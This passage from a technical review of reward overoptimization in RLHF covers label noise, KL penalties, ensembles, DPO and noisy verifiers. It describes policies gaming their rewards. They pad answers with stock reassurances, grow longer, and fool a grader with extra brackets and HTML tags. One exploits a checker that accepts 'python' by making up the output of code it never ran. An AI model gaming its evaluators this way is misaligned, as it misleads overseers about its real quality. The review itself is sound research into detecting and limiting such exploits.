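(The last figure is expected, since flipping 25% of labels that are already 20% wrong makes 35% wrong.) The pool's own inconsistency did not produce overoptimization, even though it corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. One possible reason is that annotators mostly disagree about close pairs, where mistakes do little harm, while the added flips also affect clear-cut pairs. Another is that 20% was low enough to avoid overoptimization with a dataset of this size.

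The AlpacaFarm result may depend on the small size of the dataset. When two responses are nearly tied, flipping 25% of labels leaves 10,000 labels with only as much information as 2,500 clean ones. This is close to the roughly 2,000 comparisons below which Gao and colleagues found reward models barely better than chance, although their models and data were different. The flips may therefore have left too little information, and a larger dataset might have delayed the decline. Coste and colleagues used 46,000 pairs from a similar pipeline, with a fixed gold reward model, and saw overoptimization with and without 25% flips, though the flips made it worse. For example, with best-of-n, averaging the scores of five reward models prevented overoptimization when the labels were clean but not when a quarter of them were flipped.

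In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise also lowered the gold reward for every algorithm tested. Together, these experiments are good evidence that flipped labels reduce the gain from optimization and can make the decline start earlier. They don't support the stronger conclusion that removing the flips would eliminate the decline.

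AlpacaFarm's main comparison can't support that conclusion either, because it used a different evaluator for each set of labels. People judged the policies trained on human labels, and the pool without flips judged those trained on the pool's noisy labels. For the consistent labels, the same GPT-4 prompt labeled the training pairs and judged the results. If that prompt overvalued some feature of a response, a policy that exploited the feature would have kept raising its win rate. The human evaluation shows that PPO on GPT-4's labels had improved the policy after 30 steps, but not what happened later.

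The policies learned at least one feature that both human and simulated annotators favored, which was length. Both kinds of annotators preferred the longer response more than 60% of the time, and the average response grew from about 280 characters before preference training to more than 600 after 20 steps of PPO on the simulated labels. When asked who made Berlin, the original model credited the German people in a single sentence. A policy trained on simulated labels wrote a long history that falsely claimed the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinius" or something similar.

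The experiments also used only one 7-billion-parameter model and short, simple instructions. A larger model might write different kinds of rare responses, and its reward model might generalize better from few comparisons.

### Why consistent labels can still be exploited

Consistent labels remove one source of error, but a reward model can still be wrong where its training data is sparse or the labels are systematically wrong. Even when Gao and colleagues trained reward models on error-free labels, policies overoptimized against those models.

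Stock reassurances in the responses of Bai and colleagues' overtrained policies suggest that a real AI labeler can also be consistently wrong. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy produced a firm rejection of the idea, followed by assurances that the user was valued and that it was there to listen.

A plausible explanation for such a habit is that the labeler usually preferred the warmer response, which was often right for the pairs it saw. The reward model then learned to reward warm phrases, and the policy learned to use a few that fit almost anywhere. Random flips are an unlikely explanation, given the labeler's calibration and the varied principles.

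The policy can exploit even a small error if it is consistent. Suppose 1% of responses contain a stock reassurance before training, and the reward model overrates each of them by 0.3 points. In the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of including the phrase are multiplied by e^3, or about 20, and 17% of responses contain it. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 400 and the share is 80%.

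The remedies that helped also suggest that the error was systematic. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overly reactive or accusatory responses, and the policies' behavior seemed to improve. Rewriting a principle changes what the labeler prefers, which repeated labeling would not do. Varying the principles and clamping the labels also helped, so the rewriting probably wasn't the only cause.

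Human labels can contain the same kind of error. For an earlier project, the researchers had asked crowd workers to choose the more harmless response, which favored evasive refusals. Policies trained on those labels probably became more evasive as training went on. When new evaluators were told to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones, the policies' harmlessness ratings declined late in training. This decline could have happened even if all the old labels had followed the instructions given to the crowd workers.

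Exploitation can also occur without a reward model. In an experiment from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model was given the correct answers to mathematics problems and graded the policy's answers from 1 to 5. The grade served directly as the reward. Without regularization, the grades rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, because the policy had learned to add superfluous brackets and HTML tags that led the grader to give wrong grades. The experiment used no preference labels, so the errors must have come from the grader.

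A builder can often tell which kind of error a policy is exploiting by taking the responses that score highest after a short optimization run and counting the training pairs that contain similar responses. If there are only one or two, the likely cause is too few such pairs, and labeling a few dozen more should lower the responses' scores. If there are hundreds and the labels consistently favor the feature these responses share, the reward model has learned what the labeler prefers, and the builder needs to change the labeler's prompt or get labels from people.

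## Setting the limit on optimization

A builder can limit how much the policy exploits the reward model's remaining errors by raising the KL penalty, drawing fewer responses in best-of-n, or ending training early. Flipped labels make it harder to choose the right limit because they shrink the reward model's scores as well as adding errors to them. When scores are smaller, the same KL penalty keeps the policy too close to its starting point, but the added errors make further training risky.

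### Shrunken rewards and the KL penalty

With a KL penalty of β, the optimal policy depends on the scores r only through r/β. Learned scores that are c times the true rewards therefore have the same effect as the true rewards with a penalty of β/c. For the three responses compared equally often, a flip rate of 25% shrank a true gap of 1 to 0.43. A policy trained on those scores with a penalty of 0.1 behaves like one trained on the true rewards with a penalty of 0.1/0.43, or 0.23.

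A clean run and a noisy run with the same penalty end at different distances from the starting model. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of v, and that the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of u. The exact solution then gives

gain in true reward = cv²/β

KL divergence = (c²v² + u²) / (2β²)

The table uses v = 0.3. In the last two rows, the errors vary as much as the shrunken rewards do.

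| Scores | Penalty | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewards | 0.100 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Shrunk to 43% | 0.100 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Shrunk to 43% | 0.043 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Shrunk to 43%, with errors | 0.100 | 1.7 | 0.39 |
| Shrunk to 43%, with errors | 0.061 | 4.5 | 0.64 |

When runs are compared at equal penalty, the noise seems to reduce the gain by 57%, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. At equal KL divergence, shrinkage does not reduce the gain, but the errors reduce it by 29%. Comparing at equal penalty can also make noisy labels look safer than they are, because the noisy run may end before it reaches the point where true reward falls. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its KL divergence depends only on n.

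A builder can use clean held-out labels to estimate how much to lower the penalty coefficient β. The builder multiplies every margin by the same number, chosen so that the predicted probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible, and then divides β by that number. The match will be imperfect because flips don't shrink all margins equally. Lowering β also magnifies the reward model's errors, so it makes sense to lower it in stages and check the policy at each one.

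A KL limit restricts how far the policy moves from the starting model, but the policy can still move toward responses that the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates a stock phrase, increasing its use from 1% to 17% of responses takes a KL divergence of only 0.34. Increasing it to 80% takes 3.2, which is less than the KL divergence from best-of-100 sampling. Rashidinejad and Tian proved that DPO and similar methods can fail in this way even when the policy stays close to the starting model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset can make reward hacking worse when the policy later trains online.

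### How much gain the labels can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. For any policy with a KL budget of K, they proved that

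gain in true reward ≤ v × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where v is again the standard deviation of true rewards. Up to constants, the limit is the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. A KL budget well above log M cannot buy any more true reward and risks overoptimization.

The proof combines a limit from the KL budget with a limit from the data. Raising the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations takes a KL divergence of at least g²/2, so a budget of K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. In the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels give no information about other responses, so choosing among those gives an average response. Even a policy that knew the exact reward of every response in the data could do no better than pick the best of the m that suit the prompt. If rewards are normally distributed, that response is on average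 at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

A policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses once reveals their complete ranking. The policy then draws up to e^K of the suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one. For large K and M, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

A further theorem covers labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, where mistakes occur mainly when two responses are nearly tied. Here the procedure ranks responses by their share of wins. As the number of comparisons per response grows, chance errors in these shares shrink, and the policy loses almost nothing by relying on the shares. The growth with K and M keeps the same form, but the guaranteed constant is smaller when the noise is large.

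This is less reassuring than it sounds. The upper bound is the same with and without noise because its proof assumes the policy has perfect knowledge of every compared response, so the bound can't reflect any harm from bad labels. The guarantee for noisy labels is also very loose for realistic numbers of comparisons. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of true rewards, the proof's estimate of the loss from misranking stays above one standard deviation until there are around 10^70 comparisons. The actual loss is surely far smaller, but measuring it requires an experiment.

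### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward

For that experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, in a single pass. On 128 new prompts, they optimized against each proxy, either using best-of-n with n up to 8,192 or reweighting the same responses by the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimization.

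With noiseless labels, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this peak across dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy, √M explained only 80% and M only 57%. Extra labels are a weak remedy because √log M grows so slowly, increasing by just 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

With the noisy Bradley-Terry labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, √log M explained about 95 to 96% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted very slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments with noisy labels did not include the 4-billion-parameter proxy.

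The noise may have changed the gain even though the curves have a similar shape, because each curve was fitted with its own intercept and slope, and a curve can fit equally well at a lower height. The experiment didn't include uniform flips. The peak is the reward at the best stopping point, which the researchers found using gold scores that a builder doesn't have.

Multiplying M by (1 − 2ε)² gives a rough idea of how much to tighten the limit, because a label on a near tie keeps only that share of its information.

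| Flip rate | Clean labels equivalent to 100,000 noisy ones | Reduction in KL limit | Peak gain compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 3.2 | 85% |

In best-of-n, lowering the KL divergence by 1.4 means dividing n by 4. That reduction looks too small. In AlpacaFarm, the best n was at least 64 times smaller with added label flips than with consistent labels, though the labelers also differed. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n until they added flips. The calculation also leaves out bias and the rare responses whose only label is wrong, so a builder should treat the adjustments in the table as minimums.

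### Ensembles that share their flipped labels

Coste and colleagues ran the earlier controlled test of noise and optimization, flipping 25% of labels in most experiments and 35% in one. They mainly tested whether an ensemble, a group of reward models that score each response together, could prevent overoptimization. They combined the scores of their five reward models by taking the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

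The example below shows why the choice matters. One of the five models scores response A far too high, while all five give response B a high score.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.8 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The mean picks A, and the two cautious rules pick B.

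In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores, taking the lowest score and penalizing variance, showed no overoptimization even with flipped labels, unlike taking the mean. With flipped labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the three rules had similar win rates against single reward models (57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the lowest score and 58.2% for the variance penalty). The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, where the mean won 50.8% of comparisons and the cautious rules won 58 to 59%.

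Reinforcement learning also needed a KL penalty. With 25% of the labels flipped and a cautious ensemble, Coste and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization and barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. The results were similar with 35% of the labels flipped.

However, the five members learned from the same flipped labels, so disagreement among them can't reveal an error they all learned. Their scores differ because of the random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. If a poor kind of response appears in a single comparison and the label is flipped, all five members may overrate that kind of response, and then even the lowest of their scores is too high.

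Labeling the pairs separately for each member would expose many of these errors. If labels flip independently at a rate of 10%, the chance that all five members get the wrong label for that comparison is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 if they share the label. Separate labeling takes five times as many labeler calls, and the lowest-score rule can then give good responses low scores. A good kind of response that appears only once has a 41% chance of being mislabeled for at least one member, which would be enough to lower its score. At a flip rate of 25%, that chance is 76%. The variance penalty and the median are less severe.

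Splitting the existing labels between members requires no extra calls but gives each member less training data. Coste and colleagues decided against splitting because reward models trained on less data did worse. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a method for DPO that takes the lowest of several reward estimates fitted to different parts of the data.

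### Errors that every member shares

Ensemble members can also differ in their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and built reward models on them. Summaries picked by an ensemble of these reward models, using best-of-n, won 90% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Here, averaging the members' scores worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and using the lowest score was generally worse.

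Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some exploits. About 8% of the helpfulness responses in the preference data were in list form, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share rose to about 50%. Training against any one of three of the five members alone produced about the same share. In summarization, average length doubled. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their agreement is little evidence that the reward is accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators gave a smoother reward than using one, but accuracy on mathematics problems still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

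Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared error limits an ensemble. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent members would:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of their tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.56 between them. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

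They also proved that it is impossible to identify the shared part from the members' scores without information from outside the ensemble. In a test with five reward models and 32 candidate answers per mathematics problem, no method of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. The test could have missed a real difference, because only 3% of the policy's attempts were correct.

### Cautious scores and unusual responses

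A builder who uses a variance penalty has to decide how large to make it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the penalty from the KL coefficient. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case for the builder is then

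cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average runs over the ensemble's scores. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are versions of one formula.

With few members and a small β, the version for normal distributions can be badly wrong. For response A in the example above and β = 0.1, the full formula gives 1.02, but the normal version (the mean minus the variance divided by 2β) gives −4.5, far below any member's score. At the KL penalty of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the normal version would set the variance weight at 50, but they found that 0.5 worked best in best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues note that the two uses of β need not have the same value, and they tested none of this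 on a trained policy. For an existing pipeline, it is better to rely on Coste and colleagues' finding that a wide range of weights worked well.

Ensembles take a lot of memory and compute to run. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues trained one network with three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores (*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, 2024). This achieved a gold reward similar to that of three separate reward models. But the three scores come from the same labels and nearly all the same weights, so this method saves memory without making errors less correlated.

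Another approach is to measure how unusual a response is, which doesn't depend on the labels. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward score. The table shows the accuracy of best-of-n on two sets of problems, with the small network trained only on the first.

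| Selection by | Grade-school mathematics, best n | Grade-school mathematics, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward score minus the penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so using its scores at large n made results worse.

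A penalty like this can discourage an unusual response that every member of an ensemble overrates because of the same flipped label. It also discourages unusual good responses, and it does little to reduce an overrated habit that the starting policy already has, such as offering stock reassurances.

### Stopping with fresh labels

Coste and colleagues extended a run with 25% of the labels flipped to 10,000 steps. Their ensembles' performance didn't fall, and they concluded that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. But an experiment with gold labels can't include errors that the labeler repeats, so a builder still needs an outside check to decide when to stop optimizing.

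For best-of-n, setting the limit means choosing n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose calibrating n once, on responses that have both a reward-model score and a true score. They state that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, but this requires a further condition, such as true quality rising and falling only once as the score increases. For a counterexample, suppose the only good responses score between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 95th and 97th. The chance of selecting a good one is 14.8% at n = 2, falls to 12.9% at n = 6, and then climbs to 19.0% at n = 25. Testing several widely spaced values of n is therefore safer than stopping at the first decline.

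*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests stopping reinforcement learning after scores on an outside evaluation decline twice in a row, and keeping the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). In a simulation where 60% of the runs eventually overoptimized, this rule caught 99% of them and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on the training loss leveling off caught only 38%. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

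The simulated healthy runs kept improving, which makes false alarms rare. If a policy's quality has leveled off and each measurement has independent random error, ten checkpoints have a 77% chance of containing two declines in a row. With human evaluations, a stopping rule therefore has to allow for the margin of error. One possible procedure is:

1. Set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy has trained on, and find a better source of labels than the original labeler.
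2. Save checkpoints at regular KL distances. Regular step counts are less suitable because shrunken rewards slow the policy down.
3. For each new checkpoint, collect 400 comparisons between its responses and those of the best checkpoint so far. If the new one wins more than half, it becomes the best.
4. Stop when two checkpoints in a row together win less than 46.5% of their 800 comparisons with the same earlier one.
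5. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model on new labels, since the winner of several noisy comparisons was probably lucky.

If quality hasn't changed, each check in step 4 has at most about a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. If the earlier checkpoint would truly win 56% of comparisons, the rule detects this 92% of the time with clean labels, 77% with 10% of the fresh labels flipped, and 39% with 25% flipped. Label quality matters more here than in training because there are so few labels to average over.

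After stopping, the builder can add the fresh comparisons to the training data, retrain the reward model and optimize again, collecting new labels for the next round of checks. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreased over successive rounds, but improved little after the third. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, although it left less room for optimization.

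## Training the policy without a reward model

Developers can train a policy without a reward model in two ways. DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs. The labeler can also score the policy's responses during reinforcement learning, which requires no dataset of labels. Random labeling errors affect the two methods differently.

### DPO on flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested DPO with between 5% and 50% of the preference labels wrong. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts or to give helpful replies in a dialogue. The model then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired these at random. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters determined the true preference in each pair, and simulated labelers introduced the errors. The researchers measured the win rate, which is the share of test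 prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's.

Two of the simulated labelers are the ones described earlier: one flips labels uniformly, and the other flips them mainly when the two responses are nearly tied. A third adds a normally distributed error to each response's gold reward and labels the one with the higher total as preferred.

Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting model more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, but not at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The steep drop above 40% makes sense because a label on a near tie keeps 16% of its information at a uniform flip rate of 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%.

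At equal flip rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. This is surprising because flips near ties should distort learned margins less than uniform flips. The win rate may not capture some of the difference, because it counts a slightly better response the same as a much better one. The third labeler was meant to imitate an imperfect reward model, but its errors don't depend on the responses' content, whereas a real reward model tends to misjudge similar responses in the same way. The experiment therefore compares three kinds of random error and doesn't test systematic error.

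Strengthening the KL term in DPO didn't reduce the damage, and on summaries it sometimes made the results worse. A likely reason is that a stronger KL term weakens preferences that flipped labels have already weakened. With β = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, a true margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 7.4 with clean labels, but by only 2.6 when 25% of labels are flipped. Doubling β would reduce that 2.6 to 1.6. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also lowered the win rate.

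The researchers also tried dropping pairs on which the gold model was unsure which response was better. Keeping only pairs with a confidence above 80% (a margin of 1.39) removed more than half of the data but consistently improved the policy for both kinds of noise that fall mainly near ties. It didn't help against uniform flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 99% left too little data and made the results worse for every kind of noise. A builder has no gold model and would have to measure confidence with something less accurate, such as the labeler's own probabilities averaged over both orders, so filtering would probably help less.

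### What theory predicts for DPO

The sample-size result from Im and Li is part of a broader theorem about DPO and related methods, which also predicts how accuracy changes as the flip rate rises. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The network represents each example as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Positive examples cluster around one direction and negative examples around another.
- Every preference is a choice between the same two answers. Positive examples favor one answer and negative examples favor the other.
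- Flips are uniform and independent.
- Training stops early.

The first assumption roughly holds for Llama 3.1 8B on the statements that Im and Li used. The lengths of its internal vectors varied by less than 1%, and the vectors' average cosine similarity to the center of their cluster was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction.

If the two clusters are far enough apart, the theorem guarantees with high probability that

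share of new examples ranked wrongly ≤ c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

provided that the flip rate is not too high:

ε ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and c and C are constants. The flip rate ε does not appear in the first formula, so the guaranteed error stays the same until ε reaches the limit in the second. With d = 4,096, as in Llama, the exponential is about 0.0000003 for γ = 0.2 and 0.02 for γ = 0.1, so small differences in how tightly the clusters are packed have a large effect.

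More data moves the limit toward 50%. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 makes √(log N / N) nearly eight times smaller, so a limit of 30% would rise to about 47%. Near a flip rate of 50%, the error predicted by the theorem rises almost linearly to one half.

Gao, Alon and Metzler also observed this pattern of little damage at first and a steep decline later. The theory also suggests a reason why different kinds of random noise did similar harm. Im and Li proved nearly the same bound for labels that are less reliable near the boundary between the clusters, using a corresponding flip rate. If the flip rate varies from example to example but the flips remain independent, they expect the error to depend on the average rate. They expect a higher error if the wrong labels fall in the worst possible places.

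But the theorem is about which of two fixed answers a model ranks higher, and a policy can rank given answers correctly without writing better ones. The theorem also covers only training on a fixed dataset, and Im and Li leave open the question of reinforcement learning with new feedback.

### Frozen and fresh noise

DPO or a reward model trained on a fixed dataset learns from the same flipped label in every epoch. When the labeler instead scores responses during reinforcement learning, it judges each one anew, so a random error on one response is not automatically repeated on the next similar one.

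Suppose a policy writes many different kinds of bad response, 100 times each, and a response earns 1 point if it is accepted and 0 if it is rejected. In the first row of the table, a reward model learned about each kind from one label, and 10% of those labels are flipped. In the second row, the labeler judges every response separately and makes a random error 10% of the time.

| Source of the error | Points earned by a bad kind of response | What reduces the error |
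|---|---|---|
| Frozen flips | 100 for one kind in ten, 0 for the others | More labels on that kind |
| Fresh flips | About 10 for every kind | More training updates |
| Systematic error | 100 for every kind that the labeler misjudges | A different labeler or prompt |

When label flips are drawn afresh, a good kind of response gets about 90 points. Chance rarely changes the total for either a good or a bad kind by more than 6 points, so no bad kind gains a lasting advantage.

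A policy seldom writes the same long response twice, so even a labeler that always outputs its most probable verdict rarely repeats an isolated mistake. Errors that depend on incidental wording should therefore behave like new random noise on each response. An error is systematic if it depends on something the policy can reproduce, such as a stock phrase.

Fresh noise still weakens the signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker grades each response as right or wrong. If errors are random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong responses shrinks by the factor

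1 − (share of wrong responses accepted) − (share of right responses rejected)

If both shares equal ε, the factor is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which uniform flips shrink small margins. Learning slows as the factor gets smaller and stops when it is zero. With a KL penalty, longer training may not close the gap, because the smaller rewards also keep the final policy closer to its starting point.

The experiments mostly match the formula. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 76% without noise, and failed to learn at 50%. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts, at worst, slower learning.

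The harm from errors also depends on whether they affect single responses or whole groups. Many of these studies use GRPO, an algorithm that writes several responses to a prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested both kinds of error on programming tasks, with new errors each time a prompt appeared. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points.

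Groups in which every response is wrong may explain this difference. If all eight responses in a group fail, they get equal rewards and the policy learns nothing from them. Reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal. But if each reward has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong response gets a reward. GRPO then pushes the policy toward that response. These updates point in different directions and cancel out over time, but they use up training steps.

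### When the errors can be triggered

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* excludes persistent blind spots by design. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared these blind spots with random errors by training two small models on sums of decimal numbers. A program could check every answer exactly, and the researchers added errors of their choice to its verdicts.

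Random checker errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning without changing the final accuracy much. Rejecting right answers that contained a common formatting mark had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the mark. Accepting wrong answers that fit a pattern the policy could learn did much more harm. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers by step 50, and accuracy leveled off too low.

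Accuracy was 86% with a correct checker. It stalled at 64% when the checker accepted every response containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". Accuracy fell further with "python" because the models used the word by writing code that they could not run and making up its output, so the reward reinforced a habit that made the answers wrong. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem.

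The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the policy learned to write more wrong answers of the kind the checker accepted. In another comparison, training collapsed when the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, but only plateaued when it accepted errors on both sides, even though more of its verdicts were then wrong. The outcome depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much more reward it earned by doing so. The policy didn't exploit one trigger that worked only half the time, which suggests that some inconsistency can make a policy less likely to exploit a systematic error.

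### Direct scores instead of a reward model

In the method Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the labeler scores responses during reinforcement learning. They asked the extra-small PaLM 2 model to rate each summary from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each and rescaled to between −1 and 1. If the model assigned probabilities of 50% each to ratings of 7 and 8, the average would be 7.5 and the reward 0.44.

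They also trained a policy using a reward model trained on the same small labeler's pairwise labels. Human evaluators preferred the direct-RLAIF policy's summaries to this policy's 60% of the time. Against the starting model, direct RLAIF won 74% of comparisons and the policy trained with a reward model won 68%. Both differences were statistically significant. In helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF won 66% of comparisons against the starting model, even though the starting model was also the labeler.

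This comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh versus frozen noise. Lee and colleagues suggest that results improved because querying the labeler directly avoids losing whatever the reward model fails to learn from the labels, and because the labeler does not become stale as the policy's responses change.

The switch from comparisons to ratings may matter as much. This small labeler often chose by position when it compared two summaries, which can't happen when it rates a single summary. The weighted average also removes the randomness of drawing one rating, so there was little fresh noise left for training to average out.

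Direct scoring requires running the labeler on every response during training, so Lee and colleagues used their smallest model. A reward model's training data needs to be labeled only once, so a builder can use a much larger labeler for it. The experiment did not compare direct scores from a small labeler with a reward model trained on a large labeler's labels under the same budget.

The form of the verdict also affects consistency and training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each response against a list of criteria, and a stronger model graded the finished policies. They measured consistency by having the judge repeat each verdict five times.

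Ratings from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. Training on ratings also produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, though that could easily be chance. With the larger of the two judges, ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Ratings may have helped because they produced fewer ties between responses, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal.

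Choosing a verdict format for its repeatability alone can produce a worse policy. Verdicts without explanations varied least from call to call, but asking for a verdict followed by an explanation gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Checking all the criteria in one call saved computation but usually made verdicts less accurate and less repeatable.

### Two studies of wrong answer labels

Two studies seem to disagree about how much noise reinforcement learning can tolerate. Both trained models on problems with an answer key and replaced some of the answers with wrong ones that the model itself had written. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found little loss in performance with up to 30% of answers wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found no safe level of wrong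 answers.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters |
| Problems | 2,048 in most runs, all of which the model solved sometimes but not always | 12,769 with confirmed wrong answers |
| Wrong answer used | The model's most frequent one | One that the model had written |
| Small amounts of noise | Little loss up to 30% | 1.5 points lost at 10% |
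| Large amounts of noise | Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science up to 70%, other combinations got worse from 50% | 9.8 points lost at 100% |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small loss. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 30 points on a mathematics benchmark, even when it trained on only eight problems. A loss of 1.5 points would look small next to that gain. Zhu and Kang compared each policy with one trained on clean answers, so they reported the same sort of loss as damage.

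Rahman and colleagues also made their test easier by removing every problem that the model solved in none or all of 16 attempts. The model could therefore learn from every remaining problem with a correct label. With 70% of the answers wrong, about 600 correctly labeled problems were left, far more than the eight that were nearly enough for the Qwen models in mathematics. The number of correct labels can't fully explain the results, though. Llama did worse with half the answers wrong, even though it still had about 1,000 correct ones. Its training reward was nearly as high as with clean labels, apparently because it had memorized the wrong answers.

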